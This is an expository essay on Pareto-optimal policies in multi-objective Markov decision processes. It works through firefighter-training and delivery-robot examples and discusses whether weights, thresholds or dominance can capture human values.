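# Pareto-optimal policies and their interpretation in terms of human values

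## Decisions over time with several values

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, for each situation an agent may meet. The agent can be a robot, a program that controls traffic lights or a person who follows a protocol. An agent with several objectives usually has no single best policy, because what helps one objective often hurts another. It has a set of Pareto-optimal policies instead. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Researchers in artificial intelligence study these policies partly because an objective can represent a human value such as safety, fairness or sustainability. They want to say truthfully which values a policy serves and in what proportion.

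### The Markov decision process

Most of this research starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions that goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. For example, in *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training*, Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir (2025) describe a simulated incident for training recruits, which they designed in consultation with members of the Catalan Fire Brigade. In the simulation, a fire has broken out in a block of flats in a crowded neighbourhood. Several people are still inside, and one firefighter has to decide what to do at each step until the incident ends.

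At each step the world is in some *state*. Here a state records five things: the intensity of the fire (five levels, from none to severe), the number of occupants still inside (zero to four), whether the equipment is ready, whether the firefighter's knowledge of the situation is good or poor, and their health (four levels, from perfect to incapacitated). That makes 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 400 states. The exercise normally begins with a moderate fire, four occupants, equipment not ready, poor knowledge and perfect health. At each step the firefighter picks one of five *actions*: evacuate an occupant, contain the fire, suppress it aggressively, prepare the equipment or update their knowledge.

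A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. If the state leaves out something important, such as how long a wall has been burning, it cannot affect the probabilities. The run ends when the fire is out and everyone is safe, or when the firefighter is incapacitated.

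Two ingredients remain. The *reward* is a number that comes with each step and measures how good that step was. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in a process with no natural end. For a short incident like the fire, we can set γ = 1 and add the rewards without discounting.

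The same policy can produce many different trajectories, since the world and the policy may both involve chance. One therefore judges a policy by its expected return, which is the average return over its trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. A designer who has a model of the transitions can find a good policy by planning. Otherwise, the agent has to learn a good policy by trial and error, which is reinforcement learning. With a single reward, the goal is clear. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, restate a classical theorem that a finite MDP with one discounted reward always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and always takes the same action there. There may be several such policies, but they all have the same expected return.

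### From one reward to a vector

The Catalan firefighters have at least two values to consider. Professionalism, as Osman and colleagues define it, means following the organisation's rules and procedures, which put the firefighter's own safety ahead of high-risk tactics. Proximity means responsiveness to the community, above all fast intervention when lives are at stake, even under poor conditions. Entering the building unprepared violates professionalism, but proximity may still require it if it is the only chance of getting someone out.

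A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) handles this by changing one ingredient. States, actions, transitions and discount factor stay as they were, but each step now yields a vector of rewards, with one number per objective. In the fire scenario both numbers lie between −1 (the action goes directly against the value) and +1 (it is fully in line with it):

| Action | Effect | Professionalism | Proximity |
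|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate an occupant | One person out | +1 with no fire and good knowledge, falling to 0 in a severe fire with poor knowledge | +1 |
| Contain the fire | Fire down one level | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Suppress aggressively | Fire down two levels | +0.6, or +0.3 if the equipment is not ready | +0.5 |
| Prepare the equipment | Equipment ready | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Update the knowledge | Knowledge good | +1 | −0.5 |

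A pointless action, such as containing a fire that is already out, scores −1 on both values. Evacuation and aggressive suppression can also lower health by one level if the knowledge is poor or the equipment is not ready, and by one more if the fire is moderate or worse.

Osman and colleagues let the fire change partly by chance, but the totals are easy to work out by hand without that randomness and with γ = 1. Suppose the firefighter prepares the equipment, updates the knowledge, contains the fire twice and then brings out all four occupants. The total for professionalism is 0.5 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 4 = 7.1, and the total for proximity is −0.1 − 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 4 = 3.8. A bolder firefighter does the same, but uses aggressive suppression instead of the second containment. By then the fire is low and the preparations are complete, so no health is lost, and the totals are 6.9 for professionalism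 and 4.1 for proximity. The pairs (7.1, 3.8) and (6.9, 4.1) are *return vectors*. In general, a policy's return vector lists its expected total reward on each objective, but without chance a single run is enough to compute it.

We can rank any two policies by a single reward, but to rank these two vectors we also need a view about how much proximity a given amount of professionalism is worth. Even without that view, we can rule out some policies. If a third firefighter's policy scored only 6.5 and 3.7, both colleagues' policies would *dominate* it, because they score higher on each value.

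Time matters more than the table suggests. A firefighter who cares only about proximity and picks the action with the highest proximity score at each step starts evacuating people at once. The firefighter loses two levels of health in the first rescue and is incapacitated in the second. The run ends with two people still inside and a proximity total of 2, well below the careful colleague's 3.8. The actions that best promote a value at each step can therefore differ from those that best promote it over the whole run, so one has to assess policies rather than individual actions.

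Discounting can reverse this comparison. At γ = 0.9, the careful run earns 2.01 on proximity and the rush earns 1.90. At γ = 0.8, they earn 0.94 and 1.80, so the rush looks like the better way to serve proximity, even though it leaves two people behind. Whoever chooses the discount factor therefore takes a position on what serving the value means.

Part of the oddity comes from the scores, which are designed to rate the action in its context and ignore its outcome. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the scenario, in which any step that leaves the firefighter incapacitated scores −1 on both values. This version also has 1,200 states and seven actions, since the firefighter can move between floors. It has no fixed end, so the paper compares policies over a horizon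 of 50 actions. For now, we take the scores as given, since turning a named value into a table of numbers is a separate problem.

### Why not add the values up at the start?

One objection is that the designer could decide how much each value matters, combine the two numbers into one at every step, and go back to the ordinary MDP. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has proposed a general form of this view, the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton defended a related position in 2021. They wrote that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives" and regarded multi-objective methods as answers to specialised cases. Peter Vamplew and co-authors replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021).

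The objection is partly right. If both values have a weight of one half, the careful run scores 5.45 and the bolder run 5.5. Because a weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums, the designer can weight the values at each step and give the result to any standard algorithm, which will find the same best policy. Roijers and colleagues fully accept this, and they also accept that having several objectives proves nothing by itself. But they deny that converting the values into a single score is always possible or always wise.

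Often nobody knows the weights on the objectives at planning time. For example, a public transport system may aim to keep both travel times and pollution low, while its operator buys pollution credits at a market price that keeps changing. Both objectives can be converted into money, so on any given day they combine into a single reward. But if the system is complex, computing a new plan every day may take too long. It can be better to compute in advance a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible price, and to choose from it each morning according to that day's price.

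In other cases the weights are unknown because people cannot state them. For example, a new train line would make the system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. Pricing the view by the fall in nearby house prices would keep a single reward, but Roijers and colleagues argue that this forces people to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which they find much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. This case seems to me more telling than a shortage of computing power, because the difficulty will remain even if that shortage ends.

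People also disagree about how much weight each value deserves. According to Osman and colleagues, many fire services in Ecuador traditionally honour self-sacrifice and encourage firefighters to push beyond their limits, while the Catalan brigade writes firefighter safety into its ethical guidelines and protocols. In the worked example, the careful run is the better choice when professionalism gets more than 0.6 of the weight, and the bolder run is better below that. Two services whose weights fall on either side of 0.6 therefore need different policies from the same simulation. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) warns that a single function meant to represent everyone may well capture only the average preference and neglect minority views.

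Priorities also change over time. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) calls the reduction to fixed weights a "frequent misconception" and gives the example of a traffic signal, which may prioritise clearing long queues at rush hour and lowering emissions at night. An agent that has learned one policy for one set of weights must train again when the weights change, whereas an agent with a set of policies can switch to another. Vamplew and colleagues describe a system by Harland and co-workers that monitors how the user reacts to each action. If the user seems displeased, the system apologises, updates its model of what the user wants and selects another policy.

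Even fixed and fully known priorities can cause trouble if they don't take the form of a weighted sum. Suppose a fire chief scores a run by the lower of its total rewards on two values. Two steps with rewards (0, 3) and (3, 0) add up to (3, 3), which the chief scores as 3. Scoring each step separately and adding the results gives 0. Standard algorithms depend on a run's score being the sum of its steps' scores, which is not true here. Including the run's history in the state fixes this, but Roijers and colleagues point out that there may then be too many states for the problem to be solvable in practice.

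Combining the values into one total also loses information that is important for interpretation. Under equal weights, a total of 5.5 could come from (6.9, 4.1), (8, 3) or (5.5, 5.5). Someone who has kept only the total cannot tell a policy that balances the two values from one that largely sacrifices proximity.

Keeping the values separate also takes more computation, because an algorithm has to find a set of policies instead of one. Vamplew and colleagues note that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and that most studies use two to four. Representing all the values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values would take ten. When the priorities among values are known, stable and linear, a single reward is enough to identify the right policy, so the dispute over vector rewards is about how often human values meet those conditions.

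### Where the subject comes from

The mathematics grew out of planning and reinforcement learning. Work on reinforcement learning with several criteria goes back at least to a 1998 paper by Gábor and colleagues. When Roijers and colleagues surveyed the literature, they found it growing but fragmented, with authors rarely explaining why a problem needed special methods. They proposed starting from what is known about how the user will eventually trade off the objectives, and using that to determine which set of policies to compute. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) is a later handbook for the field. In most of this work, an objective can be anything measurable, such as fuel, delay or kilos of ore, whether or not it counts as a value.

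That question comes from research on agents that represent human values explicitly. In 2018 Vamplew and colleagues argued that aligning AI with human interests is a multi-objective problem, and that giving each aspect its own reward might produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to obtain with a single reward. Researchers on multi-agent systems, where programs negotiate and reach agreements on people's behalf, also took up the study of values, because they wanted those agreements to respect ethical principles. In 2023 Montes and colleagues set out a programme of "value engineering" for agents that can reason with and about values.

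The firefighter scenario combines the two lines of work by naming each component of the reward vector after a value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also represent an agent's *value system*, meaning its preferences among the values, as a set of weights. In principle, we could then work out which values a policy serves and with what priority, or find the policy that matches a given value system.

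## What it means for a policy to be Pareto-optimal

Pareto optimality, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is easiest to see in a small example. Take a robot that delivers parcels in a busy town and has two objectives, punctuality and the safety of pedestrians. Its designers have five policies to choose from. To keep the arithmetic simple, nothing in this town happens by chance, so each policy earns the same totals in every run:

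| Policy | Punctuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 10 |
| E | 3 | 5 |

Policy A drives at full speed and never brakes for anyone, while Policy D gives way to everyone and always arrives late. The other three policies fall in between.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

Write $V_i^{\pi}$ for the expected total reward of policy π on objective i. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, say that a policy π′ dominates π if

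$$V_i^{\pi'} \ge V_i^{\pi} \text{ for every } i \quad \text{and} \quad V_j^{\pi'} > V_j^{\pi} \text{ for at least one } j.$$

In words, π′ does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates E because it is more punctual and safer. C also dominates E because it is equally safe and more punctual. The table contains no other cases of dominance. C comes close to dominating B, with twice the punctuality, but it scores one point lower on safety.

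A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no available policy dominates it. In the example, A, B, C and D are Pareto-optimal and E is not. The *Pareto front* is the set of return vectors of the Pareto-optimal policies, here (10, 0), (4, 6), (8, 5) and (0, 10). Usage varies, and Qiu and colleagues use "Pareto front" for the policies themselves. The distinction matters because policies that behave very differently can have the same return vector.

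Qiu and colleagues also prove that if a policy is not Pareto-optimal, some Pareto-optimal policy dominates it. To see why this holds for a finite list of policies, we can start from E and keep moving to a policy that dominates the current one. Each move raises at least one total and lowers none, so we never return to an earlier policy and must eventually reach one that nothing dominates. An operator who prefers more of each objective to less can therefore discard E without knowing anything else about their own priorities.

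### The best policy on one objective

A policy that is best for one objective may not be Pareto-optimal, because another policy may match it on that objective and do better on the others. A is the most punctual policy in the table, and it is Pareto-optimal there. But suppose an engineer finds a policy that is just as punctual and also brakes for pedestrians whenever this causes no delay, so that it scores (10, 3). The new policy dominates A, even though no policy can be more punctual than A.

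A is not Pareto-optimal, but it is *weakly Pareto-optimal*, which means that no other policy does better on every objective at once. No policy scores higher than A's 10 on punctuality, so none can beat A on both objectives. By the same reasoning, any policy that is best on some objective is weakly Pareto-optimal. Every Pareto-optimal policy is also weakly Pareto-optimal, but the reverse does not hold.

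Researchers sometimes confuse weak Pareto optimality with the stricter definition. *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir) first describes a policy as Pareto-optimal if no alternative improves on it on all objectives, and adds that a policy that is optimal for at least one objective therefore qualifies. This wording describes weak optimality, for which the inference is correct, but the inference fails under the stricter definition that the paper adopts later. *VC-Soup* (2026), which concerns aligning language models with several values, also uses the looser wording.

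The slip is harmless when only one return vector reaches the top score. Before the engineer's discovery, no other policy could dominate A, because it would have needed a punctuality of at least 10 and only A had that. If several policies tie for the top punctuality, one can choose the safest of them. With more than two objectives, one can break any remaining ties by the third objective, and so on.

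The difference matters for interpretation. Once (10, 3) is available, choosing it over A adds three points of safety without reducing punctuality. It would then be wrong to explain A as the policy for people who care only about punctuality and conclude that being on time requires giving up all safety.

### Decisions in sequence

So far each policy has been a single option with two scores. Now suppose the robot makes two stops and chooses one of three actions at each. It can hurry, which earns (4, 0), take care, which earns (0, 4), or compromise, which earns (1.5, 1.5). At a single stop, none of these actions dominates another. But compromising at both stops earns (3, 3), while hurrying at one and taking care at the other earns (4, 4). A policy can therefore be dominated even if it never takes a dominated action.

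The compromise is only sometimes a mistake. Hurrying once and compromising once earns (5.5, 1.5), which is not dominated by any of the other possible totals: (8, 0), (4, 4), (3, 3), (1.5, 5.5) and (0, 8). Whether compromising at one stop is a mistake therefore depends on what the robot does at the other.

Discounting also affects which policies are Pareto-optimal. If rewards at the second stop count γ times as much as those at the first, hurrying and then taking care earns (4, 4γ), while compromising twice earns 1.5 + 1.5γ on each objective. The first policy dominates the second only if γ is at least 0.6. If the designer discounts later rewards more heavily than that, compromising twice is Pareto-optimal.

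Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal also depends on where it starts, because a return vector is an expected total from a particular state or mix of states. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore define Pareto optimality at a given state. A firefighting policy that nothing dominates when the fire starts out moderate may do badly when it starts out severe. A policy's behaviour in states it never reaches also has no effect on its totals. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that an optimal policy for a single reward need not take good actions in states it never visits. The same is true of Pareto-optimal policies, so a delivery robot that never enters the market square could have a Pareto-optimal policy that includes a rule for driving straight through the crowd there.

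### Dependence on the policies allowed

A robot that does not randomise can get (4, 4) only if it can tell which stop it is at. If both stops look the same and its policy depends only on the current state, it must do the same thing at both. It can then earn only (8, 0), (0, 8) or (3, 3), and none of these dominates another. Compromising twice, which earns (3, 3), is therefore Pareto-optimal among these policies, but (4, 4) dominates it if the robot can tell the stops apart. White published a similar example in 1982 for a process that never ends.

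Grand-Clément distinguishes four classes of policies, each of which contains the next. Policies in the widest class can depend on the whole history of states and actions. Those in the second can depend only on the current state and the step number, and those in the third only on the current state. Policies in all three classes can choose actions at random, while those in the narrowest class always take the same action in a given state. "Pareto-optimal" is well defined only once we specify which class a policy is being compared against. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, write that learning the full set of Pareto-efficient policies requires policies from the narrowest class, but White's example shows that this restriction can leave out policies that dominate the ones it keeps.

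Randomness can change the verdict on the five delivery policies too. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before each run and follows C on heads and D on tails. On average it earns

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(8, 5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0, 10) = (4, 7.5),$$

which dominates B's (4, 6). The coin does not even have to be fair. Any coin that picks C between 50% and 80% of the time will do. Röpke gives a similar example with traffic lights, in which a fifty-fifty mixture of two settings has the same delay as a third setting and a better safety score. In the two-stop problem, a coin toss between hurrying twice and hurrying once earns (6, 2) on average and so dominates (5.5, 1.5). In fact, once the robot can toss coins, every policy that ever compromises is dominated.

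When more policies are allowed, a Pareto-optimal policy may lose that status, but no existing policy can gain it. E is still not Pareto-optimal, because B and C remain available. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) relies on an earlier theorem that if policies can already randomise and use the step number, letting them use the rest of the history adds no new return vectors to the front.

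It is debatable whether a coin toss should count against B. Grand-Clément points out that a randomised treatment policy would be hard to explain to doctors, since it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. *New Modelling and Solution Frameworks for Multiple Objectives, Decomposability and Impulsivity* (2026) also prefers policies without randomness, as more intuitive and easier to explain, but it keeps only those that are Pareto-optimal when compared with randomised policies as well. Applied to the delivery robot, this would keep A, C and D and drop B. The paper argues that such a set still gives the decision-maker plenty of flexibility. But if the operator would never toss a coin, B is excluded because of a policy that nobody will run, and someone who wants a safety score of at least 6 has to choose D, which is never on time.

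The same question comes up with language models. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) defines a policy as Pareto-optimal *in* a given set of policies. Its method trains one model and steers it with prompts, which allows fewer policies than training a separate model for each preference. The two approaches reached comparable Pareto fronts in the paper's experiments, so the restriction seems to have made little difference there.

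In practice, a policy is often compared only with the other policies an algorithm has found. The firefighter scenario has 400 states and five actions, so even the narrowest class contains 5⁴⁰⁰ policies, a 280-digit number and far too many to compare one by one. Algorithms with guarantees exist for some small problems. For larger ones, researchers usually take an approach like the one in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026). Its algorithm keeps a pool of policies for simulated robots, takes those that no other policy in the pool dominates as its current estimate of the front, and trains new policies to fill the gaps. Finding one policy that dominates another is enough to show that the dominated policy is not Pareto-optimal, but proving that a policy is Pareto-optimal requires an argument about every policy in the class. Without such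 an argument, researchers can only measure how good their estimated front is.

### More objectives, less information

With two objectives, it is an achievement for a policy to be undominated among many rivals. With ten, it may mean very little. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, study this with random points, each of which we can think of as a policy whose scores on the objectives are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that a policy falls short of a perfect score by $x_1$ on the first objective, $x_2$ on the second and so on. A random rival beats it on every objective with probability $v = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_d$, where d is the number of objectives. Among n policies, the chance that none of its rivals does so is

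$$(1 - v)^{n-1}.$$

Each additional objective multiplies v by a number below 1, so a rival is less likely to beat the policy on all of them. For example, a mediocre policy that scores 0.5 on every objective and has 999 rivals has practically no chance of being undominated when there are two objectives (v = 1/4), but about a 38% chance when there are ten (v = 1/1024).

Averaging over all possible scores gives the expected number of undominated policies among 1,000:

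| Number of objectives | Undominated policies out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |
| 20 | 999 |

An agent that represented all ten of Schwartz's basic values would be in the fourth row, where Pareto optimality excludes fewer than a quarter of the candidates. Real policies are not random points, so fewer will be undominated if values tend to go together, with safer policies also being fairer, and more will be if values conflict. Adding objectives still tends to leave more policies undominated, which is a practical problem for algorithms as well. Reymond and colleagues warn that the set of optimal policies can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

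Designers can therefore also defend almost any policy by adding a suitable objective. If E uses the least electricity, it becomes Pareto-optimal as soon as they add energy saving to the list. The added objective may be a good reason to reconsider E, or it may be an excuse. The definition of dominance does not determine which, because it takes the list of objectives as given.

### Should a value-aligned agent be Pareto-optimal?

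There is a natural argument that it should be. It has three premises:

1. Each reward function correctly measures how well the agent's behaviour serves the value it stands for.
2. Every value on the list is worth promoting, so that more of it is better if nothing else changes.
3. Only the expected totals matter when we compare two policies.

If π′ dominates π, then π′ serves at least one value better and none worse, so an agent that follows π misses an opportunity to do good by its own standards.

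Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue along these lines about protocols for organisations such as fire brigades. Their protocols are mathematically the same as policies, since each specifies how strongly to recommend each action in each state. They concede that it is difficult to define the function that perfectly combines an organisation's values, but think we can at least assume that it ranks any protocol above the ones that protocol dominates. They therefore propose to compute the Pareto-optimal protocols and let the decision-makers pick one. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, likewise calls Pareto optimality "a necessary condition for an agent aiming to be optimal". In that paper, though, each entry of the vector is the agent's performance in one possible environment, so the remark does not bear directly on values.

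Each of the premises is open to challenge.

**Omitted values.** *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a value as a label that gets its meaning from a ranking of trajectories by how well they align with the value. The paper considers only rankings that a reward function can reproduce. Even if every ranking is right, the list of values may be incomplete. Suppose E is the only policy that keeps the robot away from a hospice at night, and nobody thought to list quiet as a value. Then C dominating E on punctuality and safety is not a good reason to switch to C.

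Omissions from the list mostly cause false rejections. A policy that is Pareto-optimal on the short list is also Pareto-optimal on the complete list, barring exact ties, because any policy that dominated it on the complete list would do at least as well on the short list too. But a policy that fails on the short list may well be Pareto-optimal on the complete one, so rejections deserve a second look if the list might have gaps.

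As long as nothing happens by chance, dominance depends only on the order of the scores, but once we compare averages, it also depends on the scores themselves, which a ranking leaves out. For example, we could raise B's safety score from 6 to 8 without changing the order of the five policies on safety, but the coin toss between C and D, which averages 7.5 on safety, would then no longer dominate B.

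**Duties and thresholds.** Suppose a sixth policy takes short cuts through private gardens, which have no traffic and few pedestrians. It scores (9, 7) and so dominates both B and C. Someone who thinks the robot has a duty not to trespass will still reject it. On this view, the duty limits what the robot may do in pursuit of its values, and no gain in punctuality or safety justifies breaking it.

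A defender of Pareto optimality can reply that the sixth policy should never have been among the allowed policies. This seems right to me, but it means that Pareto optimality is at best a test to apply to policies that have already passed a moral test. Adding respect for property as a third objective would not work as well. C would then be Pareto-optimal again, but so would the policy that trespasses.

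Thresholds cause a milder problem. If a safety score of 5 is enough and anything beyond it has no further worth, then (8, 7) dominates (8, 5) but is no better, so the argument shows only that the dominating policy is no worse. A Pareto-optimal policy can also fall below an essential minimum, as A does with its safety score of 0. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) treats aligning language models as approximating the Pareto front, but it also calls for a hierarchy of ethical constraints and discusses methods meant to keep safety above a mandatory threshold.

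The coin toss between C and D beats B on average, but any single run scores either (8, 5) or (0, 10). A hospital pharmacy might need every delivery to score at least 4 on punctuality and at least 6 on safety. B always meets both requirements. The coin toss never does, because C is not safe enough and D is not punctual enough.

The same reversal occurs with a smoother measure of a delivery's usefulness, such as punctuality multiplied by safety, which Röpke uses as an illustration. B scores 4 × 6 = 24. If we average the coin toss first and then multiply, we get 4 × 7.5 = 30, which is better than B. If we multiply within each run and then average, we get (40 + 0)/2 = 20, which is worse. According to *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (2022), most of the literature averages first, but one should judge run by run when a user's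 utility comes from a single execution of the policy. Reymond and colleagues give the example of a hydroelectric plant manager who does not want a policy that might completely drain the reservoir, even if it is optimal, because draining it would be catastrophic for nearby towns.

How serious this objection is depends on how often the agent repeats the task and who bears the results. If the robot brings hundreds of parcels a year to the same customers, they get roughly the average result, but a town below a reservoir might not survive the first bad run.

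One remedy is to compare the full distribution of returns under each policy instead of the averages. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) discusses a criterion from economics called first-order stochastic dominance. Roughly, one policy dominates another if, for every possible return vector, it is no more likely to produce that vector or something worse on every objective. The coin toss does not dominate B under this criterion. It has a 50% chance of earning (0, 10) or worse, whereas B has no chance of a result that bad because its punctuality is always 4. B therefore remains an option, but this approach requires keeping track of whole distributions and leaves more policies to choose from.

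### Choosing among Pareto-optimal policies

Even if all the premises hold, the argument shows only that we should avoid dominated policies. Without coin tosses, that leaves A, B, C and D, which range from a robot that ignores pedestrians to one that is never on time. Röpke writes that solution sets like the Pareto front "do not prescribe a single outcome". Someone still has to choose a policy, using weights, thresholds or some other rule.

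A policy on the front is not necessarily better than every policy off it. A is Pareto-optimal and E is not, but A does not dominate E. Anyone who insists on a reasonable level of safety would prefer E to A, although they should choose C over both. Under the definition, even a tiny difference counts. A policy that earned (7.99, 5) would not be Pareto-optimal, because C dominates it, but it would still be a much more sensible choice than A for most purposes. When researchers estimate returns from simulated runs, differences that small may be noise.

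Finally, a Pareto-optimal trade-off need not be fair. Suppose the table's two columns show benefits to two neighbourhoods, north and south, rather than scores for two values. Policy A gives the north everything and the south nothing, and it is still Pareto-optimal. Switching to C would give the south five points, but C does not dominate A, because the north would lose two. To object to A, we need a further principle. One proposal is that if two return vectors have the same sum, the one with the smaller gap between its entries is better. A, B and D all sum to 10, so this principle favours B over the other two. The principle is plausible for neighbourhoods but much harder to defend for punctuality and safety, where we may have no reason to think that a point of one is worth a point of the other.

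## How weights and other utility functions pick out policies

The robot's operator still has to choose among the Pareto-optimal policies. The most common method is to give each objective a weight and take the policy with the highest weighted sum. Any function that turns a return vector into one number is a *scalarisation*, or a *utility function* if the number measures how good the vector is for someone. The weighted sum is the linear kind:

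$$w_1 V_1^{\pi} + w_2 V_2^{\pi} + \dots + w_d V_d^{\pi}$$

By convention, the weights are zero or positive and add up to 1.

### What a weighted sum can select

If every weight is positive, a policy π with the highest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. If another policy dominated π, every term in that policy's sum would be at least as large as the matching term for π, and at least one would be larger. Its sum would then be higher than π's, which is impossible because π's sum is the highest.

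The argument fails if a weight is zero. If punctuality gets all the weight, A and the engineer's improved version, (10, 3), both score 10, so an algorithm may return A. The returned policy is still weakly Pareto-optimal, because a policy that did better on every objective would also do better on those with positive weight. Grand-Clément proves both results for any class of policies.

Now let w be the weight on punctuality and 1 − w the weight on safety. The five policies in the robot table score as follows:

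| Policy | Return vector | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10w |
| B | (4, 6) | 6 − 2w |
| C | (8, 5) | 5 + 3w |
| D | (0, 10) | 10 − 10w |
| E | (3, 5) | 5 − 2w |

C and D tie when 5 + 3w = 10 − 10w, which gives w = 5/13, or about 0.38. A and C tie at w = 5/7, or about 0.71. D wins below 5/13, C wins between 5/13 and 5/7, and A wins above 5/7. B never wins, because it beats C only if w is below 0.2 and beats D only if w is above 0.5.

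B does not have the highest weighted sum for any positive weights, even if the robot cannot toss coins and B is therefore Pareto-optimal. A coin toss between C and D would dominate B, so with positive weights it would have a higher weighted sum than B. The toss's weighted sum is an average of C's and D's, so at least one of those two must also have a higher weighted sum than B.

Choosing policies by weights can exclude one that people have good reason to want. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mine owner who can send the equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients. If that site is poor enough in both minerals, no choice of weights will make it the best option.

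### The convex coverage set

A *convex coverage set* is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every choice of weights, and in which each policy is best for at least one choice. For the robot, A, C and D form such a set. If the operator's priorities are linear but not yet known, computing these three policies in advance is enough.

Randomization makes the set useful to many more operators. When all objectives share the same transition probabilities, as they do in a MOMDP, Grand-Clément shows that the return vectors of all policies form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Each corner is the return vector of a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. In a polytope, every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some set of strictly positive weights. This result depends on the polytope's flat sides. If the return vectors formed a quarter of a disc, its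 topmost point would be Pareto-optimal, but only a zero weight on the horizontal objective would select it.

If the operator can choose between policies by coin toss, the robot's front consists of two straight edges, from D to C and from C to A. The operator can reach any point on it by mixing two neighbouring policies. Mixing A and D is a mistake because a fair toss between them averages (5, 5), which C dominates. Roijers and colleagues conclude that one needs the whole Pareto front only if the utility function may be non-linear *and* the policies cannot randomise. Otherwise a convex coverage set is enough, provided we judge policies by their average returns.

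Even so, weights give the operator poor control over which policy the algorithm returns. Suppose the operator wants an average of (6.4, 6), which the robot earns by following C in 80% of runs and D in the rest. This mixture is optimal only at w = 5/13, where C, D and every mixture of the two have the same score, so an algorithm may return any of them. Qiu and colleagues count this as a weakness of linear scalarisation even where it covers the whole front.

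Away from the ties, changing the weight may not change which policy is chosen. An operator who sets w = 0.4 and one who sets w = 0.7 both get C, although the first gives safety 60% of the weight and the second only 30%.

### Weights are exchange rates

For Roijers and colleagues, a weight is how much one unit of an objective contributes to the total. Giving punctuality and safety equal weights therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they matter equally. Röpke's description of weights as "specifying the relative importance of each objective" is common but less exact.

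The difference shows up when someone changes the units. With equal weights, C wins with 6.5 points, against 5 each for A, B and D. Suppose a programmer measures punctuality in a unit a tenth as large, so that every punctuality score is ten times as high. A becomes (100, 0) and C becomes (80, 5). With equal weights, A now scores 50 and C scores 42.5, so the robot stops braking for pedestrians, even though nothing about the town or the operator's values has changed. To get the old choices back, the operator would have to lower the weight on punctuality from 1/2 to 1/11.

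This causes little trouble for minerals, because the weights are prices per kilo and a kilo is a standard unit, but it causes more for learned rewards. Suppose an algorithm learns a safety reward from people's judgements of which of two trajectories is safer. If people judge that D is safer than C and C is safer than A, scores of 10, 5 and 0 for D, C and A fit those judgements, but so do scores of 100, 50 and 0. Some methods derive a scale from how consistently people judge, but a value isn't more important just because people find it easy to judge. We therefore can't infer much about priorities from weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on two learned rewards unless we also know the rewards' scales.

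Training a language model on several rewards usually involves this kind of sum, which *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) calls a standard approach. Engineers often rescale the rewards first. For training on many different tasks, *Manifold Bandits* (2026) suggests subtracting a signal's lowest value and dividing by its range, so that tasks don't get more attention just because their rewards are numerically larger. This rescaling would undo the programmer's factor of ten.

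However, the range depends on which policies we include. Suppose someone adds a sixth policy to the robot table that nobody would ever use, with a punctuality of 0 and a safety of −30. The safety scores now span 40 points instead of 10. After rescaling, A becomes (1, 0.75) and C becomes (0.8, 0.875). With equal weights, the choice changes from C to A, which now scores 0.875 to C's 0.8375.

One can also divide each reward by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) does this with standard deviations calculated from about 5% of the training data, then doubles the weight on keeping to the topic "to reflect domain-specific priorities". Only the factor of two in the final weights expresses a priority, and the researchers chose it partly by how well the model performed on development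 data.

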